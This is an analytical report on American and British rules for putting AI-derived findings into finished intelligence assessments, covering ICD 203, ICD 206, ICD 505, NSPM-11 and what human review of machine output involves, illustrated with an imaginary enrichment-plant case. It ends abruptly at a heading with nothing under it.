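# US and British rules for using AI-derived judgments in finished intelligence analysis

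## Finished analysis and the ways AI enters it

Finished analysis is the assessment an intelligence agency writes for government decision-makers. To produce it, an analyst weighs raw material such as agents' reports, intercepted calls and satellite images, compares it with what the agency already knows, and says what it probably means. Governments impose sanctions, sign treaties and sometimes go to war partly based on these assessments, and the United States and Britain both have standards for how analysts should write them.

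Agencies now use artificial intelligence in preparing these papers to translate intercepts, identify objects in photographs, condense long files and, more recently, write first drafts. The main American standards date from before machines could write such drafts. This leaves practical questions about who must check a machine's finding when it enters an assessment, what the reader must be told about its origin, how to state its uncertainty, and what other evidence must support it. The answers depend on how an assessment is produced and where a machine can change its content.

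### From raw report to assessment

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (2026) lists the traditional stages of intelligence work as collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. Suppose a government suspects a foreign state of building a secret uranium enrichment plant. This example is imaginary, here and below, because no published account of AI at work on such a case has surfaced. A satellite photographs the site, an agent reports a conversation with an engineer, and an interception service records a call about a late delivery of parts. Specialists translate the call and measure the buildings. An all-source analyst, who combines every kind of reporting, then decides how far the pieces support one another and writes the assessment.

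*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, describes this as delegation. Martin writes that policymakers hand an intelligence service their senses and their sense-making because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. When the analyst passes some of that work to a model, the analyst delegates it again, and the policymaker may not know.

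The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has been the analytic hub in Washington since 1947, according to OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, which relays a Politico report. Other agencies also have analysts, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common policy for all of them. ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) defines a disseminated analytic product as one created by an agency's analytic component, reviewed or validated by the agency, and sent to readers outside it. Drafts also go to other agencies for coordination. An analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, sourcing checks and approval, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an online national security outlet. Readers of finished analysis include senior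 officials, military commanders, ambassadors and the president, who receives the President's Daily Brief.

Britain produces finished analysis more collectively than the United States does. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, a staff in the Cabinet Office, drafts assessments on the largest questions. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the agencies and senior officials from the policy departments, jointly approves the most important ones. The prime minister, other ministers and senior officials read these assessments. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, writes assessments for commanders and defence policy staff.

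Some practitioners want to abandon the step-by-step model. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time, with people and machines exchanging information throughout. A Cipher Brief article describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system directly in the half hour before a meeting. Such proposals affect how the rules work, because the rules apply to a product that someone reviews before release. ODNI's definition is broad enough to cover databases and interactive publications, but nobody has reviewed an answer that a system generates on demand, unless reviewing the system in advance counts as reviewing its later output.

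### The American analytic standards

In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of American assessment, misjudged Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), Gerald McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the American standards to this error. He writes that Congress passed a reform act in 2004 that required someone to answer for the quality of finished intelligence, and that this led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the standards date from 2007, and the Director approved them again in January 2015 and June 2023.

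ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current directive with later amendments, sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, which includes considering contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. The fifth standard is that it follow nine further rules of method, the tradecraft standards. In plain words, these ask an analyst to:

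1. describe the sources, data and methods behind a judgment, and how good they are;
2. say how uncertain each major judgment is, and why;
3. keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. consider other plausible explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader and spell out the implications;
6. argue clearly, with the main message first;
7. say whether the judgment has changed since earlier papers, and what changed it;
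8. be as accurate as the information allows, without dodging hard calls;
9. use maps, tables or images where they convey more than text.

It is less clear than the list suggests how much of this is binding. Every analytic product "shall" be consistent with the standards, but agencies apply them to suit the product's purpose, deadline and readers, and most of the detail under the nine headings uses "should". The firm language covers a few specific matters, such as the words an analyst may use for probability. Agencies must also run their own programmes to review products against the standards and train analysts in them every year.

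ICD 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis, as McMahon points out, and he wants ODNI to amend it to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible. Its reference to "methodologies" could be read to cover a model, but analysts have to infer that themselves. ODNI's newer directive on AI, *ICD 505*, signed in January 2025, deals with analytic bias by referring the reader to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance, even though ICD 203 does not mention AI.

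ODNI's ICD 206 requires the products it covers to give readers enough information to judge the quality and scope of the sources and to find them. Each source that the text cites directly, or on which a specific part of the analysis depends, gets a numbered endnote and a description of what affects its quality. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base.

### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

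Analysts express two kinds of uncertainty in an assessment. Likelihood is how probable an event is, such as the plant starting up within a year. Analytic confidence is how well supported that judgment is, given the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic that connects them to the judgment, and the analyst's grasp of the subject.

Likelihood and confidence can vary independently. Anyone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. A single defector with a good record might lead an analyst to call the start-up likely, but with low confidence because the judgment rests on one source. A policymaker would act differently on these two judgments, because more collection could well change the one about the start-up and may be worth waiting for, while waiting would not improve the one about the coin.

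ODNI prescribes seven bands of likelihood, each with two permitted terms. They run from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" or "nearly certain" (95 to 99 percent); "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95. Britain has its own probability yardstick. To avoid confusion, ODNI's directive bars products from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Given "We have moderate confidence that the plant will probably open", one reader might take "moderate" as a probability near one half, and another might discount "probably" by an amount of their own choosing. Using separate sentences for the plant and the evidence makes such misreadings less likely.

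### Six grades of machine judgment

One way to sort agencies' uses of AI is by how much of the judgment the AI supplies, from choosing a word to answering the policymaker's question.

Translation adds the least AI judgment, since the machine is rendering what a person has already said, but it still involves choosing between meanings. The Russian word *obogashchenie* covers both the enrichment of uranium and the processing of ordinary ore, so an intercept about a new "enrichment" line may concern a copper mine. Such errors are hard to catch when there is so much material. According to The Cipher Brief, the language programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction.

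Search has more influence because it affects which documents the analyst sees. Suppose she asks for everything on purchases of frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, and the system returns 4,000 documents in order of presumed relevance. She will read only the first few hundred. The FBI was already using AI to help prioritise incoming tips when McMahon wrote in 2024.

An object-detection model's output is itself a statement about the world. For example, a model might mark three shapes beside a loading dock as transport cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment centrifuges. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024), another *Studies in Intelligence* article, mentions rudimentary machine learning that spots irregularities in overhead surveillance. In 2026, The Cipher Brief described the analysis of full-motion video, which used to require heavy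 manual labour, as increasingly automated and continuous.

Summarising requires judging what is important. A model summarising sixty reports on the plant must leave out most of what they contain, and it may add something that isn't in them. In McMahon's hypothetical example, a surveillance team records that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says he drove "evasively" replaces an observation with an inference, and the third tradecraft standard exists to keep the two separate. Similarly, a model might turn three reports of a new fence at the plant into "the site has tightened security because of sensitive work". According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material and lets analysts question a chatbot.

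When an AI assistant drafts text, it affects the wording and emphasis of the analysis. An assistant that turns an analyst's notes into paragraphs may write that the plant will "very likely" open within a year when her notes supported only "likely", and the two terms cover different probability ranges on ODNI's scale. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency would build assistants into its analysis platforms to help with drafting, verifying findings and identifying trends. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports his remarks, citing Politico.

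At the top of the scale, the machine processes the whole file and generates an answer to the question, that the country has probably resumed work on a weapon. Under ICD 203 this answer is a judgment, a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. McMahon argues that analysts could hardly use such an output within the standards unless the tool cited its sources, separated these three elements and could explain why a rival hypothesis was weaker. He thinks tools may well be able to do this. Analysts would still need to check a plausible answer in the right format against the documents.

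These uses are ordered by how much judgment they involve, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Every agency that sees a draft will argue over a machine's conclusion about a weapons programme, but a mistranslated noun may go unnoticed. Several uses may also be combined before an analyst sees the result. One model may translate foreign-language documents, another rank them and a third summarise them, and by then a translation error looks like evidence.

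### Where an AI-derived finding begins

An AI-derived finding is a factual claim or judgment whose content comes from an AI system's output. "Three cylinders stood at the loading dock on 4 May" is an AI-derived finding if a detection model supplied it, even after an imagery analyst has looked and agreed, because her check does not change where the claim came from. An AI-only product is a report whose substance rests solely on AI outputs. An assessment that uses the cylinder count alongside ten reports from human sources contains an AI-derived finding but is not an AI-only product. A report that a model produced from end to end is still an AI-only product if an officer only fixed the formatting. Public examples of AI-only products are scarce. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a CIA report that may be an example. The Cipher Brief also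 claims that some AI-generated products from satellite and aerial imagery reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but that involvement may mean they do not qualify as AI-only.

The definition is harder to apply when an analyst writes every word herself but found her evidence through a model's ranking. Suppose a model ranked the 4,000 documents on frequency converters and she read the top 200. If her paper says that an engineer told a contact the parts had arrived, that content comes from the engineer. The finding is hers, although the model helped her locate the evidence, much as a librarian might have.

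Assessments also make claims about the whole body of evidence, such as "no reporting indicates work on a warhead" or "most sources agree that the plant is civilian". She knows the evidence as a whole only through the model's ranking. If a report of a warhead test sat at position 1,150, then "no reporting indicates" restates that ranking in her own words. Under the definition, a claim like this is AI-derived and the engineer's remark is not, even though both appear in the same paragraph by the same author, so the test has to be applied to each sentence separately.

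Analysts have always depended on selection by others. Collectors choose what to report, and keyword searches miss documents too, so it is fair to object that if a ranking taints a claim, perhaps everything does. But an analyst can state, repeat and widen the rule behind a keyword search, and she usually cannot do the same with a learned ranking. This matters because ODNI already tells analysts to draw on all relevant information and to acknowledge significant contrary information, and she cannot acknowledge a report that the system ranked too low for her to see. As a modest remedy, she could write only what she knows, for instance that the reporting she examined contains no sign of warhead work, and read a sample from further down the list before claiming more.

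### Facilitated and generated outputs

George Ellison of the University of Lancashire draws a different distinction in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a preprint essay that has not been peer reviewed. He separates AI-facilitated outputs from AI-generated ones. A facilitated output comes from automating work that analysts could do themselves, but more slowly and on a smaller scale, such as locating, collating, classifying and summarising. A generated output comes from semi-autonomous techniques, chiefly machine learning, that find patterns no analyst could have found unaided. In the suspected plant case, sorting customs records by product code would produce a facilitated output. If a clustering model grouped forty trading companies into a hidden procurement network, based on correlations nobody had thought to look for, that grouping would be a generated output.

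The distinction helps the analyst see which checks she can make. She can check the sorting by redoing a sample by hand and comparing the results. Since she cannot redo the clustering, she has to ask what data the model learned from, whether the present data resemble them, and what else could explain the pattern. Ellison insists that even a successful prediction does not prove such a model right, since the event may have happened by chance.

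The line between AI-facilitated and AI-generated outputs blurs in several places. In the companion essay, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), Ellison concedes that it can be hard to draw because tools often combine the two. He also sorts partly by task and partly by technique, which can give conflicting answers with current tools. A summary of sixty reports counts as facilitated because a person could write one, but a modern summary comes from a deep-learning model, a technique he places on the generated side, and it may contain a sentence that none of the reports supports. Translation raises the same problem. Ellison's scheme also puts the ranking of 4,000 documents in the milder, facilitated category, where its effect on the claim "no reporting indicates" is easiest to overlook. An analyst could in principle have read all the documents,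 but that does not support the claim if nobody did. His distinction is best used to choose a method of checking, while the origin of a claim's content should determine whether the claim is AI-derived.

### How widely agencies used these tools in 2026

Practice has changed quickly since 2024. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a September 2024 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that some managers of analysis banned generative AI or severely limited it. It also found that where tools were in use, managers often confined them to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

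By April 2026 the CIA had tested about 300 AI projects over the preceding year, The Decoder reported. That figure covers tests in fields that included data processing and translation, and does not show how many projects went into regular service or were used in a finished assessment. Ellis also described a plan to make "AI co-workers" part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that summer that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). An NSA reorganisation with a new mission centre for AI was due to begin in October 2026 and to be fully running in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, citing the trade press).

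Much less is publicly known about British use. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but no comparable count of British projects has surfaced. The most relevant figure here would be the share of finished assessments that contain an AI-derived finding, but none has surfaced for either country.

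## Which American rules are in force and how binding they are

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to withdraw the main presidential rules on AI in national security and order officials to write new ones. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, is the directive that matters most for finished analysis. It probably remains in force, but parts of it rely on the text Trump withdrew. The older analytic standards, ICD 203 and ICD 206, do not depend on that text, so analysts must still describe their sources and state their uncertainty, whatever happens to the rules on AI.

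How binding a rule is depends largely on who issued it. Only Congress can repeal a statute. A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch until a president withdraws it. The Director of National Intelligence issues Intelligence Community Directives, which bind the intelligence agencies, and the agency heads then write their own procedures. Guidance and ethical principles are weaker because officials may have to consider them but don't have to reach any particular result.

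### The 2020 Principles and Ethics Framework

In 2020 the US intelligence agencies adopted six principles for AI and a longer guide to applying them. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence and now head of the CIA, presented both, and Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI* reports that the Director had approved them. The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commit the agencies to obey the law, to be as open with the public and readers of intelligence as secrecy allows, to reduce bias, to apply human judgment, to make systems secure and accurate, and to draw on outside science. The document calls these principles "general norms". They leave existing laws, orders and policies unchanged, and agencies "should" follow them when applying those rules.

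The US Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) consists mostly of questions for staff to consider, such as when a person needs to be involved and who that person should be. The introduction warns that the guide is not a checklist and that some of its ideas will not apply everywhere. One firmer sentence states that every system "must" go through accuracy testing before deployment. But this only requires testing the system, and a detection model could pass and still miscount the cylinders in one photograph of the suspected plant.

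The Principles and the Framework gained some force in January 2025, when ODNI issued ICD 505. Clause D.3.d requires agencies to build privacy and civil liberties safeguards into their AI, including adherence to ethics guidance such as these two documents. It is unclear what adhering to the Framework's questions involves. On a sensible reading, an agency must consider them and be able to show that it did, but may decide that some do not apply. The clause also covers only privacy and civil liberties. An assessment of a foreign enrichment plant may raise neither issue, in which case the Principles remain norms.

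### The statute and the interim guidance

The only statute in this group is section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, now 50 U.S.C. 3334m. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on AI for the intelligence agencies. It is legally the strongest of the American instruments, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it. Analysts have little reason to read it, however, because the duty falls on the Director, and the rules that apply to analysts are the ones the Director issues to meet that duty.

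ODNI also issued interim guidance in 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and drafting assistants. It is unclear whether this guidance is still in force. Interim guidance is normally replaced by permanent guidance, and ICD 505 created a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies with the power to issue a permanent version. If ODNI wrote the interim guidance to carry out the 2024 presidential rules, Trump may also have ended it when he rescinded those rules. A US Intelligence Community web page still listed the guidance on 7 July 2026, a month after Trump's memorandum, but it also listed the 2024 Governance Framework, which Trump had already rescinded, so the listing doesn't settle the question.

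### NSM-25 and ICD 505

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024) on 24 October 2024, and the Governance Framework came out the same day. Together they restricted some uses of AI in national security and set minimum practices for managing the risks of others. Because they were presidential instruments, they bound the Director of National Intelligence as well as the agencies, but neither is now in force.

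Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, twelve weeks after NSM-25 and three days before Trump took office. It binds the intelligence agencies, and most of its operative clauses use "shall". Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, register its models in a central inventory, test them for unexpected changes in performance and audit them. The most important provisions for finished analysis are in D.6, which covers staff responsibility for analysis, notice to recipients and the ability to reject a machine's findings.

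ODNI left some AI outside the directive. Agencies may try out a product before buying it without applying ICD 505, as long as they do not otherwise use it in operations. A parent department's tool is also exempt if it has no intelligence purpose and does not sit on intelligence networks. The exemption that matters most to analysts covers AI that anyone can use free of charge. It applies if the agency gets access on the same terms as the public, has not modified the tool and obeys other applicable rules. Only clause D.5.b, on risk management, still applies to such a tool. An agency may have other grounds for forbidding an analyst to put a foreign newspaper article about the plant through a free translation site. If it allows this, the clauses on notice and review do not cover the result, though they would cover the same sentence if it came from the agency's own translation system.

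Under Trump, ODNI kept the directive but made technical amendments to reflect three orders he signed on 20 January 2025, on diversity programmes, gender and the repeal of earlier orders. It left in a reference to Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked that same day. This suggests that ODNI did not think a reference to a revoked order invalidated the directive, although an official making narrow amendments could also have missed it.

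### What Trump put in place of NSM-25

In NSPM-11, Trump set four aims for AI in national security: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

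The memorandum has no rules for AI-derived findings in an assessment, including who must check them, what readers must know about their origin, how to express their uncertainty or what must corroborate them. Its closest provision requires a training curriculum on using AI systems and understanding their limitations. Whether ICD 505 is still in force therefore matters a good deal, because that directive contains rules on human responsibility and notice.

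Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", but Trump did not define "associated guidance" or list the documents it covers. The Governance Framework clearly qualifies, since Biden's White House issued it as a companion to NSM-25. The 2020 Principles and Ethics Framework clearly do not, because they are four years older than NSM-25. ICD 203 and ICD 206 clearly do not qualify either, but ICD 505 is harder to classify.

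### Whether ICD 505 survived

The argument that the directive is no longer in force starts with its own text. In clause D.1.b, Haines wrote that the directive "advances the goals and direction" of NSM-25 and the Governance Framework. In D.5.b, she required every intelligence agency's risk framework to include, at a minimum, the restrictions and risk practices in those two documents. Because the directive serves the memorandum's goals and borrows its rules, it looks much like guidance associated with the memorandum.

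Trump used "guidance" in the White House memorandum broadly enough that it can cover ICD 505, although a defender of ICD 505 might argue that it is a directive establishing policy and that guidance is something weaker. Section 3(e) of the memorandum refers to "the guidance called for in this section", which includes a governance policy and an update to a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons.

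The argument that ICD 505 survives rests on the Director's legal authority to issue it. Haines cited the National Security Act of 1947, section 6702 and Executive Order 12333, a standing order on intelligence activities, as her authorities for the directive, but did not cite NSM-25. Rescinding NSM-25 therefore removed one of the directive's purposes but left its legal authority intact. Trump also provided in section 7(a)(i) that nothing in his memorandum impairs authority that the law grants to the head of an agency.

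The Director's authority to issue AI policy means that the Director could keep ICD 505 or replace it with something quite different, but it does not show that Trump left the directive in force. A president can tell the Director to withdraw a policy without changing the statute that allows the Director to make one, and "associated guidance" could be an instruction of that kind.

The better argument comes from section 3(e), which requires agency heads to update "all relevant policies and guidance" to fit the memorandum once the new guidance has appeared. This implies that existing policies continue until agencies revise them. If everything connected with NSM-25 had lapsed on 5 June, there would be much less to revise. Agencies do have plenty of other policies to update, so the requirement could make sense even if ICD 505 had lapsed. But ICD 505 governs AI across all the intelligence agencies,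 and it would be odd to order an update of AI policies that left it out.

The rest of ICD 505 also makes a silent repeal less likely. Much of the directive covers administrative matters that have little to do with the differences between Biden and Trump, such as how to classify the output of a model that has been exposed to secret data. If the whole directive had lapsed in June, agencies would have lost those rules three months before the replacement policy was due. Trump could have intended that, but he would probably have named the directive.

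So ICD 505 is probably still in force, with some of its provisions weakened. This conclusion is based on public texts, and government lawyers may have settled the question in an unpublished document.

### Which clauses still work

Even if the directive is still in force, some of its clauses refer to rules that no longer exist. The table sorts the clauses that affect finished analysis.

| Clause of ICD 505 | Subject | Link to the rescinded text | Likely position |
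|---|---|---|---|
| D.6 | Staff responsibility, notice to recipients, power to reject findings | None | In force |
| D.7.b | Tracing data from input to output, as far as practicable | None | In force |
| D.7.c | Design that lets staff meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 | None | In force |
| D.3.d | Privacy safeguards, including the 2020 ethics documents | None | In force |
| D.4.c | Periodic audits | None | In force |
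| D.3.e, repeated in E.2.g | Impact assessments | Two of its three standards | Duty remains, standard unclear |
| D.5.b | Common risk framework | Its minimum content | Unclear |
| D.1.b | Statement of purpose | Complete | Outdated, but it imposed no duty |

ODNI connects the AI directive to the analytic standards in D.7.c, which requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with ICD 203 and ICD 206. This requirement does not depend on NSM-25. If the tool that summarises sixty reports on the plant doesn't show which report supports which sentence, the analyst cannot write the source notes that ICD 206 requires without going back to the documents. D.7.c makes this a problem for the agency that designed or deployed the tool, as well as for the analyst who has to use it.

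Under D.3.e, agencies must assess the impact of their AI in line with NSM-25, the Governance Framework and guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The first two are no longer in force. An agency could reasonably conclude that it must still carry out the assessments, with the privacy officer's guidance as the only remaining standard. But that guidance was presumably written for use with the 2024 rules, so it may not be enough on its own.

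The force of D.5.b is less certain. It refers to practices "established in" the 2024 texts, but Haines did not specify whether she meant those texts as they stood on a given day or as later changed. A later repeal would make no difference under the first reading, but would leave the reference empty under the second. The wording fits the first reading somewhat better, partly because D.5.b lacks the phrase "or successor documents", which Haines used in D.3.d when referring to the 2020 ethics documents.

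On that reading, however, D.5.b would keep in force the practices that the president rescinded, and officials in this administration seem unlikely to insist on that. D.5.b also allows the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies to add restrictions and practices to the framework. An officer who wanted to keep some of the 2024 practices could therefore adopt them as ODNI's own, provided they did not conflict with NSPM-11.

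If D.5.b is empty, agencies have no common minimum practices to apply or waive. D.5.b is also the only clause that covers free public tools, so no substantive rule in ICD 505 would then govern the translation site in the earlier example.

An analyst who wants to put the cylinder count into her assessment is still responsible for what she writes, and the recipient should still learn of the AI's part in it, subject to the directive's exceptions. The damage is mostly to the rules for earlier steps, as it is unclear what risk assessment her agency had to do before it gave her the detection model.

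### The replacement rules and their deadlines

Trump set several deadlines in NSPM-11. Within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with requirements for implementation and reporting. A classified annex was due by the same date. Within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, defence and intelligence officials had to prepare a joint strategy on AI risk and a standard set of methods for testing AI systems.

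A week after NSPM-11, Trump ordered the re-establishment of the committee responsible for the September policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The committee was to have a chair from the National Security Council staff and members from ODNI, OMB, the NSA and the defence department. Because it deals mainly with cybersecurity, it may write an AI policy that covers system security thoroughly but says little about whether analysts should believe a system's output, though ODNI's membership gives analysts some voice.

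The October documents have a similar emphasis. The risk strategy must set baseline security practices and protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. The test methods are closer to the analyst's concerns because they cover validation, which checks whether a system performs well enough for its purpose but does not establish that any one output is true.

Both dates have passed, but whether officials met them still needs checking, as does whether ODNI has revised ICD 505 since June. Checking the deadlines is difficult because an agency could meet all of them without publishing anything. Officials had to "issue" the September policy, which need not mean publishing it. The 120-day deadline for the October documents does not require publication either, because the strategy and the test methods go to White House officials for review before any publication. The test methods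 may also be classified.

Even if the September policy had appeared on time, it would not have changed ICD 505 by itself. Trump's memorandum requires agency heads to update their rules after the new guidance appears and to review their guidance every year after that, but it sets no deadline for the first update. The old text of ICD 505 could therefore remain in force for some time alongside a new policy that contradicts parts of it, and an analyst would need to consult her agency's lawyers about any conflict.

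### What M-25-21 would bring

Trump said the September policy should stay as close as appropriate to the rules for AI systems outside national security, such as OMB memorandum M-25-21 from April 2025. M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on matters such as people's rights or safety.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use, train its operators and maintain human oversight. It must also consider feedback from users and the public, and give people affected by a decision a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements in some cases. Several of the requirements resemble those already in ICD 505, so a similar policy could again give D.3.e and D.5.b something to refer to. Both administrations share at least the idea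 of an impact assessment.

Finished analysis fits this pattern badly, though. An analyst weighs the cylinder count alongside many other pieces of evidence before any official sees it, and her judgment about a foreign plant is not itself a decision about anyone's rights. Officials could easily conclude that the detection model is not high-impact. The case for calling the clustering model high-impact would be stronger if the Treasury imposed sanctions on the forty trading companies it picked out largely because of its output.

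Appeals and public feedback would also be hard to transfer to secret work, which may be why Trump asked for consistency only "to the extent appropriate". Even the practices that transfer easily concern the AI system and do not cover how an analyst should word a machine-derived finding or what other evidence she needs before relying on it.

### The "Super Intelligence" pages

The official vocabulary has also changed under Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, presidential actions or other historical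 documents. But an agency that labels AI-produced material in a new assessment may now have to write that SI produced it.

The order does not change which technologies the rules cover. Trump gave SI the existing statutory definition of AI, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, and ICD 505 and NSPM-11 rely on the same definition. This could change, since Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A new statutory definition might alter the scope of NSPM-11, which refers to the statute. ICD 505 spells the definition out, so it would probably be slower to change.

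One version of the US Intelligence Community website already uses the new name. Its page of AI documents lists an SI Ethics Framework, Principles of SI Ethics, the 2024 Governance Framework under an SI title, and the interim guidance on "Foundation SI Models". The dates attached to this version don't establish when it was published, because one is in August 2025, more than a year before the order, and the other is in November 2026, which is still in the future. The wording suggests that the page went up after 29 September. Its four entries match those on the US Intelligence Community page of 7 July apart from the name. This comparison covers only the titles, and ODNI could have edited the documents themselves, although the order did not require it to rewrite old ones.

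The retitled page is not a reliable guide to what is in force, because it still includes the Governance Framework that Trump rescinded in June. ODNI's archive has a copy of ICD 505, but ODNI no longer updates the site, according to a notice above its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. Readers therefore can't tell from the archived copy whether ODNI has since revised or cancelled the directive.

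### Whether the old rules slowed adoption

To justify replacing NSM-25, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls it outdated and claims that it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". In NSPM-11, Trump blamed previous administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors, and said that competitors had meanwhile fielded their own systems with little regard for oversight or civil liberties.

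The argument for this is reasonable. If a new model overtakes the last one within months, an approval process that takes half a year can leave analysts with outdated tools. Impact assessments, inventories and waiver reports all take staff time, and a cautious manager may find it easier to refuse a tool than to complete the paperwork. Analysts without a good search tool will also miss documents, though no one will record those omissions as AI failures.

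But NSPM-11 gives no figures or examples to show that NSM-25 had this effect, and the public evidence is thin. NSM-25 did not cause the managers' bans and limits on generative AI that the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in September 2024, because Biden had not yet signed it. The CIA ran most or all of its roughly 300 AI tests while NSM-25 was in force, which makes it hard to believe that the rules halted adoption. The count does not refute Trump's claim, though, since without the memorandum the CIA might have run more tests, and more of what it tested might have reached analysts. ICD 505 lists faster adoption as one of the purposes of governing AI.

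The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy, gives agencies little information on how to protect them, and mostly works against them. EPIC contrasts this with NSM-25's emphasis on human rights, civil rights and privacy.

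EPIC is right that the accountability section of NSPM-11 lacks detail. It states what agencies must respect but contains almost no procedure for doing so, although the September policy could supply some. The text gives less support to the charge that most of the memorandum works against rights, because much of it deals with computing capacity, hiring, security and test methods. Faster deployment may well increase the risk to privacy, but that depends on the checks that accompany it. EPIC is also mainly concerned with the people whose data the agencies process. A rule that protects them well can still leave a minister or a president with a badly sourced judgment about a foreign plant.

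Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz give a more mixed verdict in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published four days after the memorandum. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, treats the memorandum as mainly a matter of trust. Nguyen wants less abstract debate about governance and more effort to make it work, with infrastructure for accountability and enough leverage to stop a few firms from capturing the market. He expects governments' requirements and purchases over the next three years to determine who operates at scale, and on whose terms, for a generation.

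Nguyen's emphasis on purchasing is useful because the choice of tool limits what an analyst can do later. NSPM-11 already requires agencies to use contracts or other means to stop a vendor from disabling a system or changing it without approval. An agency could use the same contracts to require a summarising tool to link each sentence to its source report. Without such a term, the agency may struggle to meet D.7.c, and the analyst may have to trace the sources by hand.

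## Human review: what it means and whether it works

American officials use "human oversight" for several different activities. Take the detection model that counted three cylinders in a photograph of the suspected enrichment plant. People might oversee it in four ways:

1. An official approves the system for use, normally after testing it on photographs whose contents the agency already knows.
2. An analyst checks the output by opening the photograph and counting the cylinders herself.
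3. A manager approves the final product by reading the assessment and agreeing to release it.
4. An analyst or manager has the power to overrule the machine, for instance by changing the count to two or leaving it out.

An agency can have any one of these without the other three. A model that counts correctly in 95 of 100 test photographs will probably still be wrong in about one real photograph in twenty. The manager who approves the assessment usually sees a sentence about cylinders and never opens the photograph. An analyst who can freely change the count will leave a mistake in place if she doesn't look at the photograph.

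Human review in the full sense means that a person examines an output and has the power to challenge, reject or replace it. It is also the part of oversight that takes the most work, because an agency approves a system once, or once per version, but has to keep checking outputs for as long as it uses the system.

### What the 2020 and 2024 texts asked for

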